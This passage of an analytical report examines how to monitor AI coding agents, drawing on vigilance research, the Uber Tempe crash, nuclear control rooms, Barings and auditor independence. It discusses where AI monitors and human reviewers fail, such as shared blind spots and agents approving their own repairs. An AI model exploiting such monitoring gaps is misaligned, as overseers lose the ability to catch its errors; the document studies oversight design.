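*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) offers some support for this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and Song planted five errors in each. A single review in the original session found 28% of the errors, and a review in a fresh session found 27%. For errors about whether the work suited its intended setting, the original session found 18% and the fresh one 13%, though Song didn't test that difference. The only alternative that a fresh review clearly outperformed was a second review in the original session. Giving the fresh reviewer the original request didn't improve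 its results.

The study is too weak to settle the matter. Song excluded one of the three runs of single same-session review because its records might not be the model's real output, and couldn't fully verify the others. With that run included, review in a fresh session would have been significantly better overall. Song also planted the errors, so the model reviewing its own work was looking for mistakes it hadn't made, which probably made self-review look better than it is.

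Models may also have information about their own uncertainty that other models lack. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes training a model to check its own factual answers and abstain when unsure. When the training examples were written by a model from another family, the model didn't learn when to abstain and answered too readily. The proposed explanation is that each family represents uncertainty differently. This experiment concerns training, though, and doesn't show that a model is better than others at reviewing its own finished work.

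The author's knowledge of the work is a good reason to consult the author, but someone else can approve it. A monitor that has repaired a change can list its doubts, the inputs it tried and the alternatives it rejected, and a fresh reviewer can read that list alongside the original request. The list should contain things the reviewer can check, not arguments for approval. Auditors likewise aren't allowed to check their own work, however well they know it.

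Finding a different reviewer can be difficult when the operator trusts few models. If it trusts only one, the most capable alternative may be the worker itself, and asking the worker to approve the monitor's repair defeats the purpose of monitoring. That leaves a person or reliable tests. Tests are especially useful against blind spots the models share, because a program that crashes does so whatever the models believe about it. However, a test written by the model that wrote the repair may contain the same misunderstanding.

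Sending the change back to the worker also avoids the problem, because the monitor is still checking code it didn't write. If the two models come from the same family, they may still miss the same errors, but that risk existed before the monitor was given extra work.

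## Human monitors with a second task

If an operator has no second trusted model to review a repair, a person has to do it. Unlike models, people lose attention as they watch and get worse at detecting rare signals, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A second task could worsen this decline by using up attention or reduce it by relieving boredom, and some experiments support each possibility.

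### How detection declines

In 1943, the British Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. To find out, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report every double jump. Detection dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly afterwards (Hemmerich, Luna and Martín-Arévalo, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

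*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces detection curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals per hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just over 50% within 80 to 120 minutes. Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

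Detection rates can fall because people become more reluctant to report doubtful signals (a higher threshold), get worse at telling signals from everything else (poorer discrimination), or stop looking. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about how much each cause contributes, partly because the causes are hard to separate. Someone who looks away for a minute catches no signals and raises no false alarms, which in the data resembles a higher threshold combined with poorer discrimination.

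People also report signals more readily when signals are common. In a 1969 experiment that the review describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of signals from 2% to 36%. As the share rose, people reported more of the real signals and also raised more false alarms. In the experiments below, between 5% and 20% of items were signals. An engineer who sees 5 bad changes in 1,000 would probably flag changes less readily than the volunteers in those experiments flagged signals.

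### Two explanations

*Is Semantic Vigilance Impaired by Narrative Memory Demands?* (Epling, Edgar and colleagues, 2019) sets out the two main explanations. According to resource theory, watching is hard mental work that drains a limited supply of attention faster than it recovers, and a second task would drain it even faster. According to the rival theory, watching is too dull to hold people's attention, so their minds wander. A second task could then help, up to a point, by keeping them engaged.

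Even if the second explanation is right, a combined role may still catch less, because a second task can flatten the decline while lowering the level at which it starts. If a monitor's catch rate starts at $a$ and falls steadily by $b$ per hour, its average over a watch of $T$ hours is

$$a - \frac{bT}{2}$$

Suppose a dedicated monitor starts at 95% and loses 10 percentage points per hour, while a combined monitor starts at 90% and loses 2. The combined monitor has the higher average only on watches longer than 75 minutes. On a half-hour watch, the dedicated monitor averages 92.5% and the combined one 89.5%. If a rest restores the starting level, an operator who can relieve monitors every half hour gets a higher average from dedicated monitors.

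### Experiments in which a second task helped

Luna, Barttfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive load mitigates the executive but not the arousal vigilance decrement*, had 96 students watch a screen for 33 minutes. Every four seconds the screen showed either a row of five arrows or a running counter. The middle arrow was clearly out of line with the others in a fifth of the displays, and the counter appeared in another fifth. The students were in four groups, which saw the same kinds of display but had different instructions.

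Two groups only watched for the misplaced arrow. One pressed a key when they saw it, and the other pressed a key for every normal row and did not press when they saw it. A third group only had to stop the counter as quickly as possible, and a fourth did both tasks. The two groups that only watched for the arrow caught it 89.8% and 88.5% of the time, and their detection rates declined over the session. The group that did both tasks caught it 93.5% of the time, with no measurable decline.

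But people with the second job were only about as good as the other groups at telling misplaced arrows from normal ones. They were more willing to report a signal. Luna and colleagues counted false alarms only on the normal rows that looked most like signals, and the rate was 19.4% for people with the second job, compared with 13.3% and 15.3% for the other groups. That difference wasn't statistically significant. People with the second job may have been more willing to report a signal because both jobs used the same key, so they had to press it twice as often as those who pressed only for the misplaced arrow.

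Mental fatigue, rated on a scale from 1 to 9, also rose more in the groups that only watched for the arrow (2.4 points) than in the group that did both jobs (1.5 points). Luna and colleagues think a theory that borrows from both explanations fits best. In that theory, the total amount of attention stays the same, but people gradually lose control over where it goes, and more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts.

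The benefit disappeared when people had a third task. In an earlier study with the same displays, 40 people also had to report which way the middle arrow pointed on every normal row. They caught only 81.8% of the signals, and their catch rate fell about as much as it did for people who only watched for the arrow. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the one within the main experiment.

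Mishler and Chen's *Boring but Demanding* tested a task closer to a real monitoring job. 117 licensed drivers watched a 45-minute video from inside a partially automated car and had to press a key whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line, which 68 of 1,350 did. One group had no other task. A second group also answered eight spoken questions on general knowledge, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third group also answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles per hour.

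The drivers who only watched caught 94.5% of the hazards, as did those who answered questions about the road. Those who answered general questions caught 98.0%, a difference of between two and three hazards per driver, with no significant change in false alarms. Unlike in Luna and colleagues' experiment, this group was also slightly better at telling hazards from normal traffic. But everyone's reactions slowed over the drive, even with the general questions.

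The drivers never had to answer a question while a hazard was on the screen, which is when a second task is most likely to cause a miss. The experiment therefore shows only how occasional questions affect attention between hazards.

St. John and Risser reported in 2007 and 2009 that a simple thinking task could reduce the decline in performance during a target-spotting exercise, and that it worked better when physical signs of inattention triggered it. In *Combating Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, Carretta and French (2012) gave people the task on a schedule that imitated those triggers, and compared this with a condition without the task. Detection declined over time, and the extra task made no difference. If the original benefit was real, it may depend on giving people the task just as their attention slips, which a fixed schedule of labels or support tickets wouldn't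 do.

### Experiments in which a second task hurt

The largest experiment is evidence that a second task can instead make monitoring worse. For *Working memory load and the vigilance decrement* (2011), Helton and Russell had 745 people watch for a target among letters while holding verbal or spatial information in memory. Others did matched tasks that required no memory. Performance declined more over time when people had to remember something, both in reaction time and in the ability to tell targets from other letters.

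Epling and colleagues found that a second task lowered detection but did not make it decline faster. They showed 35 students a word every 1.25 seconds for five minutes, and the students pressed a key if it named a living thing. In one condition, the students also listened to a story about a building fire, knowing they would be tested on it. In the other, they heard a similar recording cut up into nonsense, so any difference came from following the story and not from the sound.

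Following the story lowered the catch rate from 65.9% to 61.6%, while false alarms hardly changed. The catch rate didn't decline significantly over time in either condition, so an experimenter who looked only for a steeper decline would have concluded that the story did no harm. The students also remembered the story less well than when they only listened to it.

A combined role could also mean alternating between jobs. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) tested whether switching tasks refreshes people. In their first experiment, 266 students watched for small ovals that appeared slightly too far from the centre of the screen. Partway through, one group rested for just under two minutes, one switched to watching for a letter, and one carried on. Helton and Russell scored the students' sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination.

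| During the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Slowdown in reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| A different watching task | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
| The same task | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

Students who switched to the other task slowed down less than those who continued with the same one, but their accuracy fell just as much. In a second experiment with 521 students and a wider range of tasks, resting again worked best and continuing with the same task worked worst. An engineer who switches from reviewing one agent's code to checking another's labels probably gets little rest.

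### What might explain the difference

These are the experiments that reported catch rates both with and without a second task:

| Second task | Catch rate when only watching | Catch rate with the second task | Decline over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a counter | 89.1% | 93.5% | Removed |
| Stopping a counter and reporting arrow directions | 89.1% | 81.8% | About the same |
| Eight general questions | 94.5% | 98.0% | Reduced |
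| Eight questions about the road | 94.5% | 94.5% | About the same |
| Following a story | 65.9% | 61.6% | None in either case |

Some of the differences arise because the second task can compete with monitoring for the same sense. The drivers had to look at signs on the right to answer questions about the road, while the hazards came from the opposite lane. The general questions left their eyes free. Mishler and Chen suggest that both kinds of question made people more alert, but that having to look at the signs cancelled this benefit for the road questions.

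However, two tasks can interfere even when they use different senses. Epling and colleagues' students read the words and heard the story but still did worse, perhaps because both tasks required language. In Helton and Russell's memory experiment, verbal and spatial loads both made the decline steeper. *Vigilance Performance Declines Faster When Monitoring for a Signal in Two Modalities* reports that people who watched and listened for targets at the same time were less accurate than people using only one sense, and that their detection of sounds declined faster.

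Complexity also matters. Luna and colleagues cite a combined analysis of four experiments by Stearman and Durso, who found no decline in detection when people did two tasks, but worse detection when the instructions were complicated. This fits the poor results of the group that had three jobs. It also suggests that long labelling guides could make detection worse.

A second task doesn't seem to prevent the decline in vigilance just by keeping attention on the scene. Mishler and Chen describe an air traffic control study in which clicking on each aircraft as it entered the airspace did prevent the decline. But in their own study, questions about the road also directed attention to the scene and didn't help.

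The timing of the second task fits more of the results. Mishler and Chen point out that helpful second tasks tend to be brief, occasional and separate in time from the monitoring, while harmful ones tend to be continuous, use memory and overlap with it. Luna and colleagues' counter never appeared at the same time as the arrows, but following a story or holding something in memory competes with every item to be monitored. The main exception is Carretta and French's finding that an occasional task made no difference.

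If timing is the explanation, the second tasks that help a human monitor also produce very little. Eight ten-second questions take up about 3% of a 45-minute drive. Any short conversation could keep an operator just as alert, and a rest might do more. A monitor who labels every change, however, must make two decisions about each item, much like the people who had to check each arrow's position and also report its direction.

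None of these experiments involved reading code. Most of the volunteers were students, and the signals disappeared within seconds. A code change stays on the screen until the engineer decides, so a moment's inattention doesn't cause a miss, but a tired or distracted engineer may approve the change without reading it properly.

### Anaesthetists who read or teach

Anaesthetists monitor patients for hours, and during most operations little goes wrong. In *Effects of Intraoperative Reading on Vigilance and Workload during Anesthesia Care* (Slagle and Weinger, 2009), trained observers sat in on 172 routine operations and recorded what the anaesthetist was doing. Neither the anaesthetists nor the observers knew that reading was of special interest. Every 7 to 15 minutes, the observer switched on a red light near the patient monitors and timed how long the anaesthetist took to notice it.

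Anaesthetists read during 60 of the operations (35%), for an average of 29 minutes. They took just under 30 seconds to notice the light whether or not they were reading. The researchers also compared these operations with similar ones in which nobody read, and again found no significant difference.

This is good evidence that reading in quiet periods does little harm, but not that a compulsory second task would be equally safe. The anaesthetists chose when to read, and did so only in the stable period between putting the patient under and waking them up. Their workload was also lower when they read than when they didn't, which may have hidden any slowing caused by reading.

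The light is also only a rough substitute for a patient in trouble. At the average interval, it would have come on two or three times per operation while the anaesthetist was reading, or roughly 160 times in all. That is enough to detect a large change in the average response, but too few to detect rare lapses in which an anaesthetist misses a real problem.

Teaching gave a different result. *Multiple Measures of Anesthesia Workload During Teaching and Nonteaching Cases* (Weinger, Reddy and Slagle, 2004) used the same kind of light in 24 operations. According to *Teaching anesthesia during surgery may be a distraction*, a summary from the US health research agency AHRQ, anaesthetists who were teaching responded significantly more slowly while patients were going under and waking up. These are the busiest parts of the job, and it is harder to stop teaching than to stop reading.

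The contrast suggests that a human monitor can safely do more kinds of work if they are free to drop it at any moment. An engineer who labels old changes when the queue is empty is like the anaesthetist who reads, while one who has to finish a repair as new changes arrive is more like the anaesthetist who teaches. The studies covered different operations and measured workload as well as attention, so the comparison doesn't show that the freedom to stop caused the difference.

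### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the one human operator on board was responsible for watching the road and taking over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

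Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The one in the driver's seat watched the road. The other, the event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted unexpected behaviour or unusual situations. Uber then fitted the cars with a tablet that made tagging easier, and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. This let the company put more cars on the road.

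The new tagging duty was light. While the car was moving, operators could tag only events that took one or two touches of the screen, and only when it was safe. But they had to look away from the road to tag them.

The operator in the Tempe crash had driven the same route 73 times in self-driving mode since her training. She last used the tablet about 19 minutes before the crash, to tag a moment when the self-driving system had disengaged. She then switched the system back on. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed that she hadn't touched it and that it had displayed nothing that needed a response.

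Her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and video:

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
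| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, with the pedestrian now in a driver's normal view | Looking down |
| 1.2 | System predicts a collision and, as designed, holds back braking for a second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the actual operator's distraction by the phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

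The operator hadn't tagged anything for 19 minutes before the crash, so the crash isn't evidence that tagging distracts a monitor. It also can't show that boredom during the trip led her to use the phone, because the show was already playing when the car reached the public road. She may have expected to be bored, but we can't tell from the records.

The crash shows what an operator can lose by merging two jobs. An event tagger sitting beside the driver could also have noticed a hazard, and would have seen the phone. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person took away a safeguard and gave the driver more to do. Nobody can know whether a tagger would have prevented this crash, but merging the jobs removes a second observer even when the tagging is easy.

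The break-even rule therefore has to compare the combined role's catch rate with that of both people together. A company that counts the second person's pay as the cost of labelling will see a large saving from a tablet that makes labelling quick, but it will overlook the hazards that person catches. Suppose the driver catches 90% of hazards and the second person, despite the laptop, notices 30% of those the driver misses. Together they catch 93%, so moving the labelling to the driver loses three percentage points even if it takes none of the driver's attention.

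Poor supervision made the loss worse. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. Each car had two people for part of that period and one for the rest, so the total doesn't show whether phone use increased after the change.

The NTSB also noted that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. As a worker improves, its monitor sees fewer mistakes and has less reason to keep looking, whether or not it has a second task.

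When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. The driver only watched the road and took over when necessary, while the passenger tagged events and acted as a second watcher. A camera alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. Uber also lowered the top speed to 25 mph and made the software brake in emergencies, so later results can't show how much the second person helped.

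### Supervising AI agents while working

Anthropic's paid testers, who approved an agent's commands while working on code, also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The drop resembles a vigilance decrement, though the testers may also have learned from a long run of harmless requests that approving was safe.

Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, which a decline over time can't explain. Part of the reason may be that the coding mattered more to them than the safety check. Mishler and Chen's drivers were mainly watching the road and occasionally had to answer a question, whereas the testers were mainly coding and the safety check interrupted them. An interruption that refreshes someone who is watching can annoy someone trying to finish other work, and approving a permission request is the quickest way to get rid of it.

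Automated command monitors now handle most of these requests. Engineers therefore see fewer harmless requests, but each one that still reaches them is more likely to matter and arrives while they are thinking about something else. Before judging the command, they have to work out what the agent was doing, which a monitor who had been following the session would already know.

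## How other professions separate checking from doing

An engineer who writes code while supervising an agent has to divide their attention, like a nurse or reactor operator with other tasks while on watch. Medicine and nuclear power both have rules about what else people on watch may do. Banks and accounting firms also separate checking from doing, but mainly because people who do the work, or profit from it, have a motive to judge it kindly, however much attention they can give it.

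Rules that protect a checker's attention usually depend on how fast things could go wrong, and they allow small extra jobs when the danger is low. Rules that protect the checker's judgement depend on who gains from a favourable verdict, so they can forbid combining two roles even when the checker has plenty of time.

### Watching a sedated patient

Sedatives can slow a patient's breathing or block the airway, so somebody has to watch the patient during a procedure. *Practice Guidelines for Sedation and Analgesia by Non-Anesthesiologists* (Gross, Bailey and colleagues, 2002) sets limits on what else that person may do, depending on how deeply the patient is sedated.

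| Sedation | Patient's condition | What the person watching may also do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Responds to speech or a light touch and breathes without help | Minor tasks they can interrupt, once the patient is stable |
| Deep | Responds only to repeated or painful stimulation and may need help to breathe | Nothing |

In both cases, the person watching must be someone other than the practitioner performing the procedure. The guidelines don't cover lighter sedation, because the risk is so small. According to Guideline Central's *Moderate Procedural Sedation and Analgesia*, the 2018 guidelines for moderate sedation still let the person watching do minor tasks, and add that this person must have the authority to call for help.

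Limiting the watcher to interruptible tasks fits the evidence on anaesthetists, who seemed to cope better with reading than with teaching. But Gross and colleagues based this limit on the opinions of a panel of consultants, because they found no studies of whether a separate watcher makes patients safer. The consultants rated statements from 1 to 5, and agreed more strongly with allowing short, interruptible tasks during moderate sedation (median 5) than with banning all other duties during deep sedation (median 4).

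Because propofol can take someone from light sedation to general anaesthesia very quickly, Gross and colleagues recommend the precautions for deep sedation whenever a practitioner uses it, even if the goal is only moderate sedation. A software company could likewise assign a dedicated monitor to any change to its login code, however harmless the change looks.

Even during deep sedation, the person watching the patient has some other duties. The American Society of Anesthesiologists requires whoever "administers and monitors deep sedation" to do nothing else, so one person can both give the drug and watch its effects. This makes sense because the patient's readings determine the next dose. Gross and colleagues also note that writing down vital signs by hand ensures that somebody knows how the patient is doing. If a machine keeps the record, they want alarms set to alert the staff. For a monitor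 of code, the closest equivalent to the handwritten record is probably a short note of what it checked, which takes some effort but keeps its attention on the code change.

### The adviser in the control room

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the operators didn't realise it. More than two hours passed before a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suspected the valve. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had plants add a shift technical adviser, an engineer who helps the crew work out what is happening in an emergency.

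The NRC's *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992) draws on the psychologist James Reason to explain why a newcomer may see what the crew has missed. Operators who press the wrong button can notice that the result isn't what they intended, but those who have misunderstood the problem get no such signal, because their actions all go as planned even though the plan is wrong. In one set of simulated emergencies, operators never noticed their own errors of diagnosis, but people with "fresh eyes" did.

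The NRC then had to decide whether a shift supervisor could double as the adviser. In letters between the NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety (NRC, 1984), one committee member, Jesse Ebersole, objected that the plant would lose an independent view. He compared the adviser to a third crew member in a cockpit, who he thought would have prevented a recent airliner crash in Washington. The NRC's staff checked with the crash investigator, who said the investigation had concluded the opposite. The staff also cited a presidential task force, which had found that accidents declined over the years when airlines flew jets with two-person crews. That decline could have had many other causes, so it is weak evidence about the third crew member.

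The staff conceded that a supervisor would find it harder to keep an independent view, but they thought supervisors made up for this because they had experience of running the plant and the crew would be more likely to listen to them. Another committee member, David Ward, thought a separate engineer would act as a "back-seat driver" in an emergency.

The commission approved its policy in September 1985. *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader* (Partlow, 1992) encloses a staff paper that describes the two options. A plant could give the adviser's job to a senior operator who had a degree in engineering or physical science or an engineer's licence, or it could put a dedicated adviser on each shift. The commission preferred the combined role. By 1991, 32 reactors had chosen it and 79 used dedicated advisers.

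### How the combined role worked in emergencies

The NRC's study covered 17 events between 1990 and 1992 and found that the combined role made some crews perform worse. When a senior operator became the adviser, the other senior staff had to take over that operator's usual work, and some were overloaded. The adviser had also been too involved in running the plant to see the problem afresh.

| Plant | Adviser | What happened |
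|---|---|---|
| Dresden | Also directed the control room | The adviser spent much of the event telephoning officials, and nobody challenged a supervisor's mistaken order to open some valves |
| Monticello | Also managed the shift | The crew didn't foresee how far the plant would cool, until an operator returning from elsewhere suggested closing the steam valves |
| Diablo Canyon | Dedicated | The adviser watched the safety display and told the supervisor that one warning was probably false |
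| Crystal River | Dedicated | Operators wrongly bypassed an automatic safety system, and a visiting manager noticed |
| Fort Calhoun | Dedicated, with a separate person for telephone calls | The crew diagnosed the problem quickly |

Switching roles caused another problem at Dresden, because the supervisor who took over the control room had an office out of sight of the instruments and may have known less about the state of the plant than the person who became the adviser.

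The study is useful but not conclusive. Its investigators warn that they didn't choose the events at random and that their analysis is essentially expert opinion. At Crystal River, a dedicated adviser was present while others made serious mistakes. At another plant, Catawba, an engineer who happened to be in the control room for something else helped the crew correct a wrong diagnosis.

Too much distance from the work also causes problems. At 20 of the reactors with dedicated advisers, the adviser was on call and spent much of the shift outside the control room, sometimes in sleeping quarters. Staff at several plants seemed to have little confidence in their advisers. The 1985 policy encouraged dedicated advisers to read the logs and attend shift handovers so that they would know the plant's state without running it. A monitor can likewise read the history of a change without having written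 any of it.

### Two jobs that fall due together

Vermont Yankee had its adviser lead the fire brigade during fires. According to Partlow's letter, the NRC objected because a fire can cause a reactor emergency, so the plant could need an adviser and a fire brigade leader at the same time. The NRC took no action then because it was reviewing the whole policy.

The adviser's average availability would not show this conflict. If fires take up one hour a year but cause a third of the serious emergencies, the adviser is free 99.99% of the time and still unavailable for a third of those emergencies. A monitor that repairs code could have the same problem. When a worker starts to malfunction, it makes more bad changes that need repair, so the monitor spends the most time on repairs when checking matters most.

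Something similar happened in June 1991, when lightning struck the Yankee-Rowe plant and cut its normal telephone lines. Once the crew had stabilised the plant, the supervisor sent the adviser to another building to report to the plant manager over a telephone that still worked. Nobody had planned this as part of the adviser's job. In an emergency, people give urgent errands to whoever seems free, which includes anyone who is only watching.

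In October 1993 the NRC issued a notice about advisers who also had other roles during their shifts, such as leading the fire brigade or making the calls. NRC's *Issue 175* reports that researchers then surveyed seven plants and found that none had a systematic method for deciding how many people a shift needed. The NRC still concluded that it had too little evidence to justify a general rule, and it closed the issue in 1996 without new requirements.

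The NRC has since moved further from requiring a separate post. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) reports that the rules for new reactors the agency announced in March 2026 give companies more freedom in how they meet safety goals. Under eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, companies must explain how operators will get engineering help in a situation that their procedures and training don't cover, but they don't have to provide a dedicated adviser. The history therefore supports keeping an adviser free during an emergency more strongly than it supports forbidding the adviser any other job.

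### Barings: a trader who kept his own records

In the early 1990s, Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British bank. He was in charge of both trading and settlement, and had enough time for both. Settlement staff confirm each trade, record it and arrange payment. They normally work independently of the trader, so their records expose any loss the trader fails to report.

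Leeson put losing trades into an error account numbered 88888 and had a programmer leave it out of most of the reports that went to London. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, in its 1995 report on the collapse, compared the profits he reported with the real results:

| Period | Reported profit | Real result |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million loss |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million loss |
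| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million loss |

The bank's losses, including £2 million in 1992, came to £827 million. This was more than it could absorb, and it collapsed in February 1995.

In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned that Leeson could carry out trades and then have them recorded as he wished, and they recommended taking settlement away from him. Managers still hadn't done so when the bank failed. Those managers valued Leeson for his apparent profits and stood to earn bonuses from them.

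The bank needed a record that Leeson couldn't alter, kept by someone who gained nothing by hiding a loss. Divided attention wasn't the problem, because Leeson already knew about the losses.

### Auditors who also give advice

Company auditors have a milder conflict. They check a company's accounts for investors, but the company pays them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, a US energy company, and another $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in late 2001 after admitting it had overstated its profits. Critics argued that Andersen had been reluctant to challenge a client that paid it so much.

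The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 lists services that a firm may not provide to a public company while it audits that company. Most of these services would leave the auditor checking its own work. They include bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets, actuarial work and running the internal audit. The others would have the auditor act for the client, for example as its manager, investment banker or lawyer. The auditor may still provide other services, including tax advice, if the audit committee of the company's board approves them in advance. Accounting firms may also sell the forbidden services to companies they don't audit.

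The law keeps auditors from having to find fault with their own work, but it doesn't remove the basic conflict of interest, because the client still pays them for the audit and often for tax advice as well.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the consulting fees did. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies paying their auditors more for other work were more likely to narrowly meet profit forecasts and made larger discretionary adjustments to their earnings. Both can be signs that managers are manipulating the accounts. Share prices fell when companies disclosed high fees, but the researchers described the effect as economically small.

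*Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) questioned the result. Unusual adjustments are common in companies with unusual performance, and the paper found no systematic evidence of bias after accounting for performance. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined a harder decision, whether to warn that a struggling company may not survive. It found no significant link between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to give that warning.

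In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) examined whether companies that paid more for each type of service later had to correct their accounts more often. They found no significant link for two services that Congress had banned, financial system design and internal audit. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors had to correct their accounts less often.

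That last result supports the main argument for combining the roles, that consulting teaches auditors about the client. An auditor who has worked through a company's taxes knows where its figures come from and which ones depend on guesswork. Knechel and Sharma (2012) also reported that, before the 2002 law, auditors who did more consulting for a client finished the audit sooner, with no sign that quality suffered.

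But companies choose how much advice to buy. Well-run companies may buy more tax advice and also make fewer accounting errors, in which case the auditor learned nothing useful from giving the advice. Studies that link fees to poor accounts have the opposite problem, since a troubled company may need more consultants. None of these studies randomly assigned consulting work to auditors, so they can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

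The argument from learning is weaker for a monitor. An auditor remembers last year's work, but a model that starts afresh for every check has no record of an earlier repair unless the operator stores one, and a different monitor can read that record too.

### Approving software changes

Computer security's version of the rule is control AC-5 in *SP 800-53*, a catalogue of safeguards from NIST, the US standards agency. Federal agencies use the catalogue, and many companies copy it. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document which duties must be split between different people, and then to set access rights that support the split. According to NIST, this reduces the chance that someone can abuse their access without an accomplice. One of its examples is that the people who control access to a system shouldn't also control the audit logs.

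AC-5 lets each organisation decide which duties to separate. As in the sedation guidelines, the recommendation depends on the possible harm. NIST includes the control in its recommended sets for systems where a failure would do moderate or severe harm, but not in the set for low-impact systems.

Companies that handle payment cards follow a standard called PCI DSS. Under version 4, if they review custom code by hand before release, the reviewer can't be the author, and management has to approve the result.

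GitHub, a site where many companies keep their code, doesn't let people approve changes they submitted themselves. But a reviewer can still add a correction to someone else's change and then approve the whole thing, just as a monitor might repair a change and then pass it. Companies can prevent this with a setting that allows the correction but requires approval from someone other than the last person to add code.

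Coding agents created another gap, because when an engineer asks an agent for a change, the agent counts as the author. The engineer could then approve work that they had ordered and perhaps largely designed. When GitHub launched its own coding agent in 2025, it barred both the agent and the developer who requested a change from approving it.

These rules are based only on accounts, though. If an engineer copies an agent's code into a change submitted under their own name, a colleague has to approve it, but the colleague might not know that an agent wrote it. And if two agents run on the same model, they can satisfy a rule that requires different accounts even though the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the author.

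### The case against human review

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Monperrus argues that companies should stop requiring people to review most code changes. He first points out that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working time on review, and that a change often waits more than a day for a response. He also argues that agents can now find defects, enforce standards and explain code to newcomers more cheaply than colleagues can.

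He also argues that it makes little sense to have agents write code and people check it. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with a subtle error that a person is unlikely to spot by reading. Reviewers under pressure approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. As agents write more, the review queue grows and the reviews get worse, so checking delays the work without protecting the company from errors.

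Monperrus would keep reviewing code separate from writing it. He proposes that an independent agent review the code, while a person reads a summary and steps in when the agents are unsure or the risk is high. People would still approve novel designs, dangerous changes and code for which someone must take legal responsibility. He recommends using several reviewers, based on different models where possible, because a model may miss the kind of flaw it tends to introduce.

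Monperrus's argument about people is persuasive, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers approved. His claim that agents can take over is less well supported, because he presents no new experiment and lists as open questions whether agents find more defects than people and whether one agent can reliably check another. Reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment did little better than guessing, which is discouraging on the second question. Monperrus also describes agent reviews as deterministic, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that current judges sometimes change their verdicts when given the same request twice.

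He also sees an advantage in letting a reviewing agent find a problem, write the fix, run the tests and finish the job without waiting for anyone. But the reviewer would then approve its own code, so his proposal needs another agent to review the fixes.

### Teams too small to separate the roles

A company with two engineers can't give every job to a different person. In its internal control standards for federal agencies, the US Government Accountability Office tells managers with this problem to design other controls against fraud and error, most of which involve someone reviewing the work afterwards.

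Guidance for smaller public companies, published in 2006 by the accounting group COSO, gives examples of how a manager can check a company's books. The manager can read reports of individual transactions and check some against the original documents. They can also count stock or equipment and compare it with the books, or review the bookkeeper's reconciliations. A similar check in software would be for a colleague to read an urgent fix the morning after an engineer releases it alone.

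If a reviewer reads a random share $s$ of the changes and recognises a bad one with probability $r$, the chance of finding at least one of $n$ bad changes is

$$1-(1-sr)^n$$

With $r$ at 80%, and assuming that each detection is independent, this gives:

| Bad changes made | Reviewer reads 10% of changes | Reviewer reads 50% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 40% |
| 10 | 57% | 99% |
| 30 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

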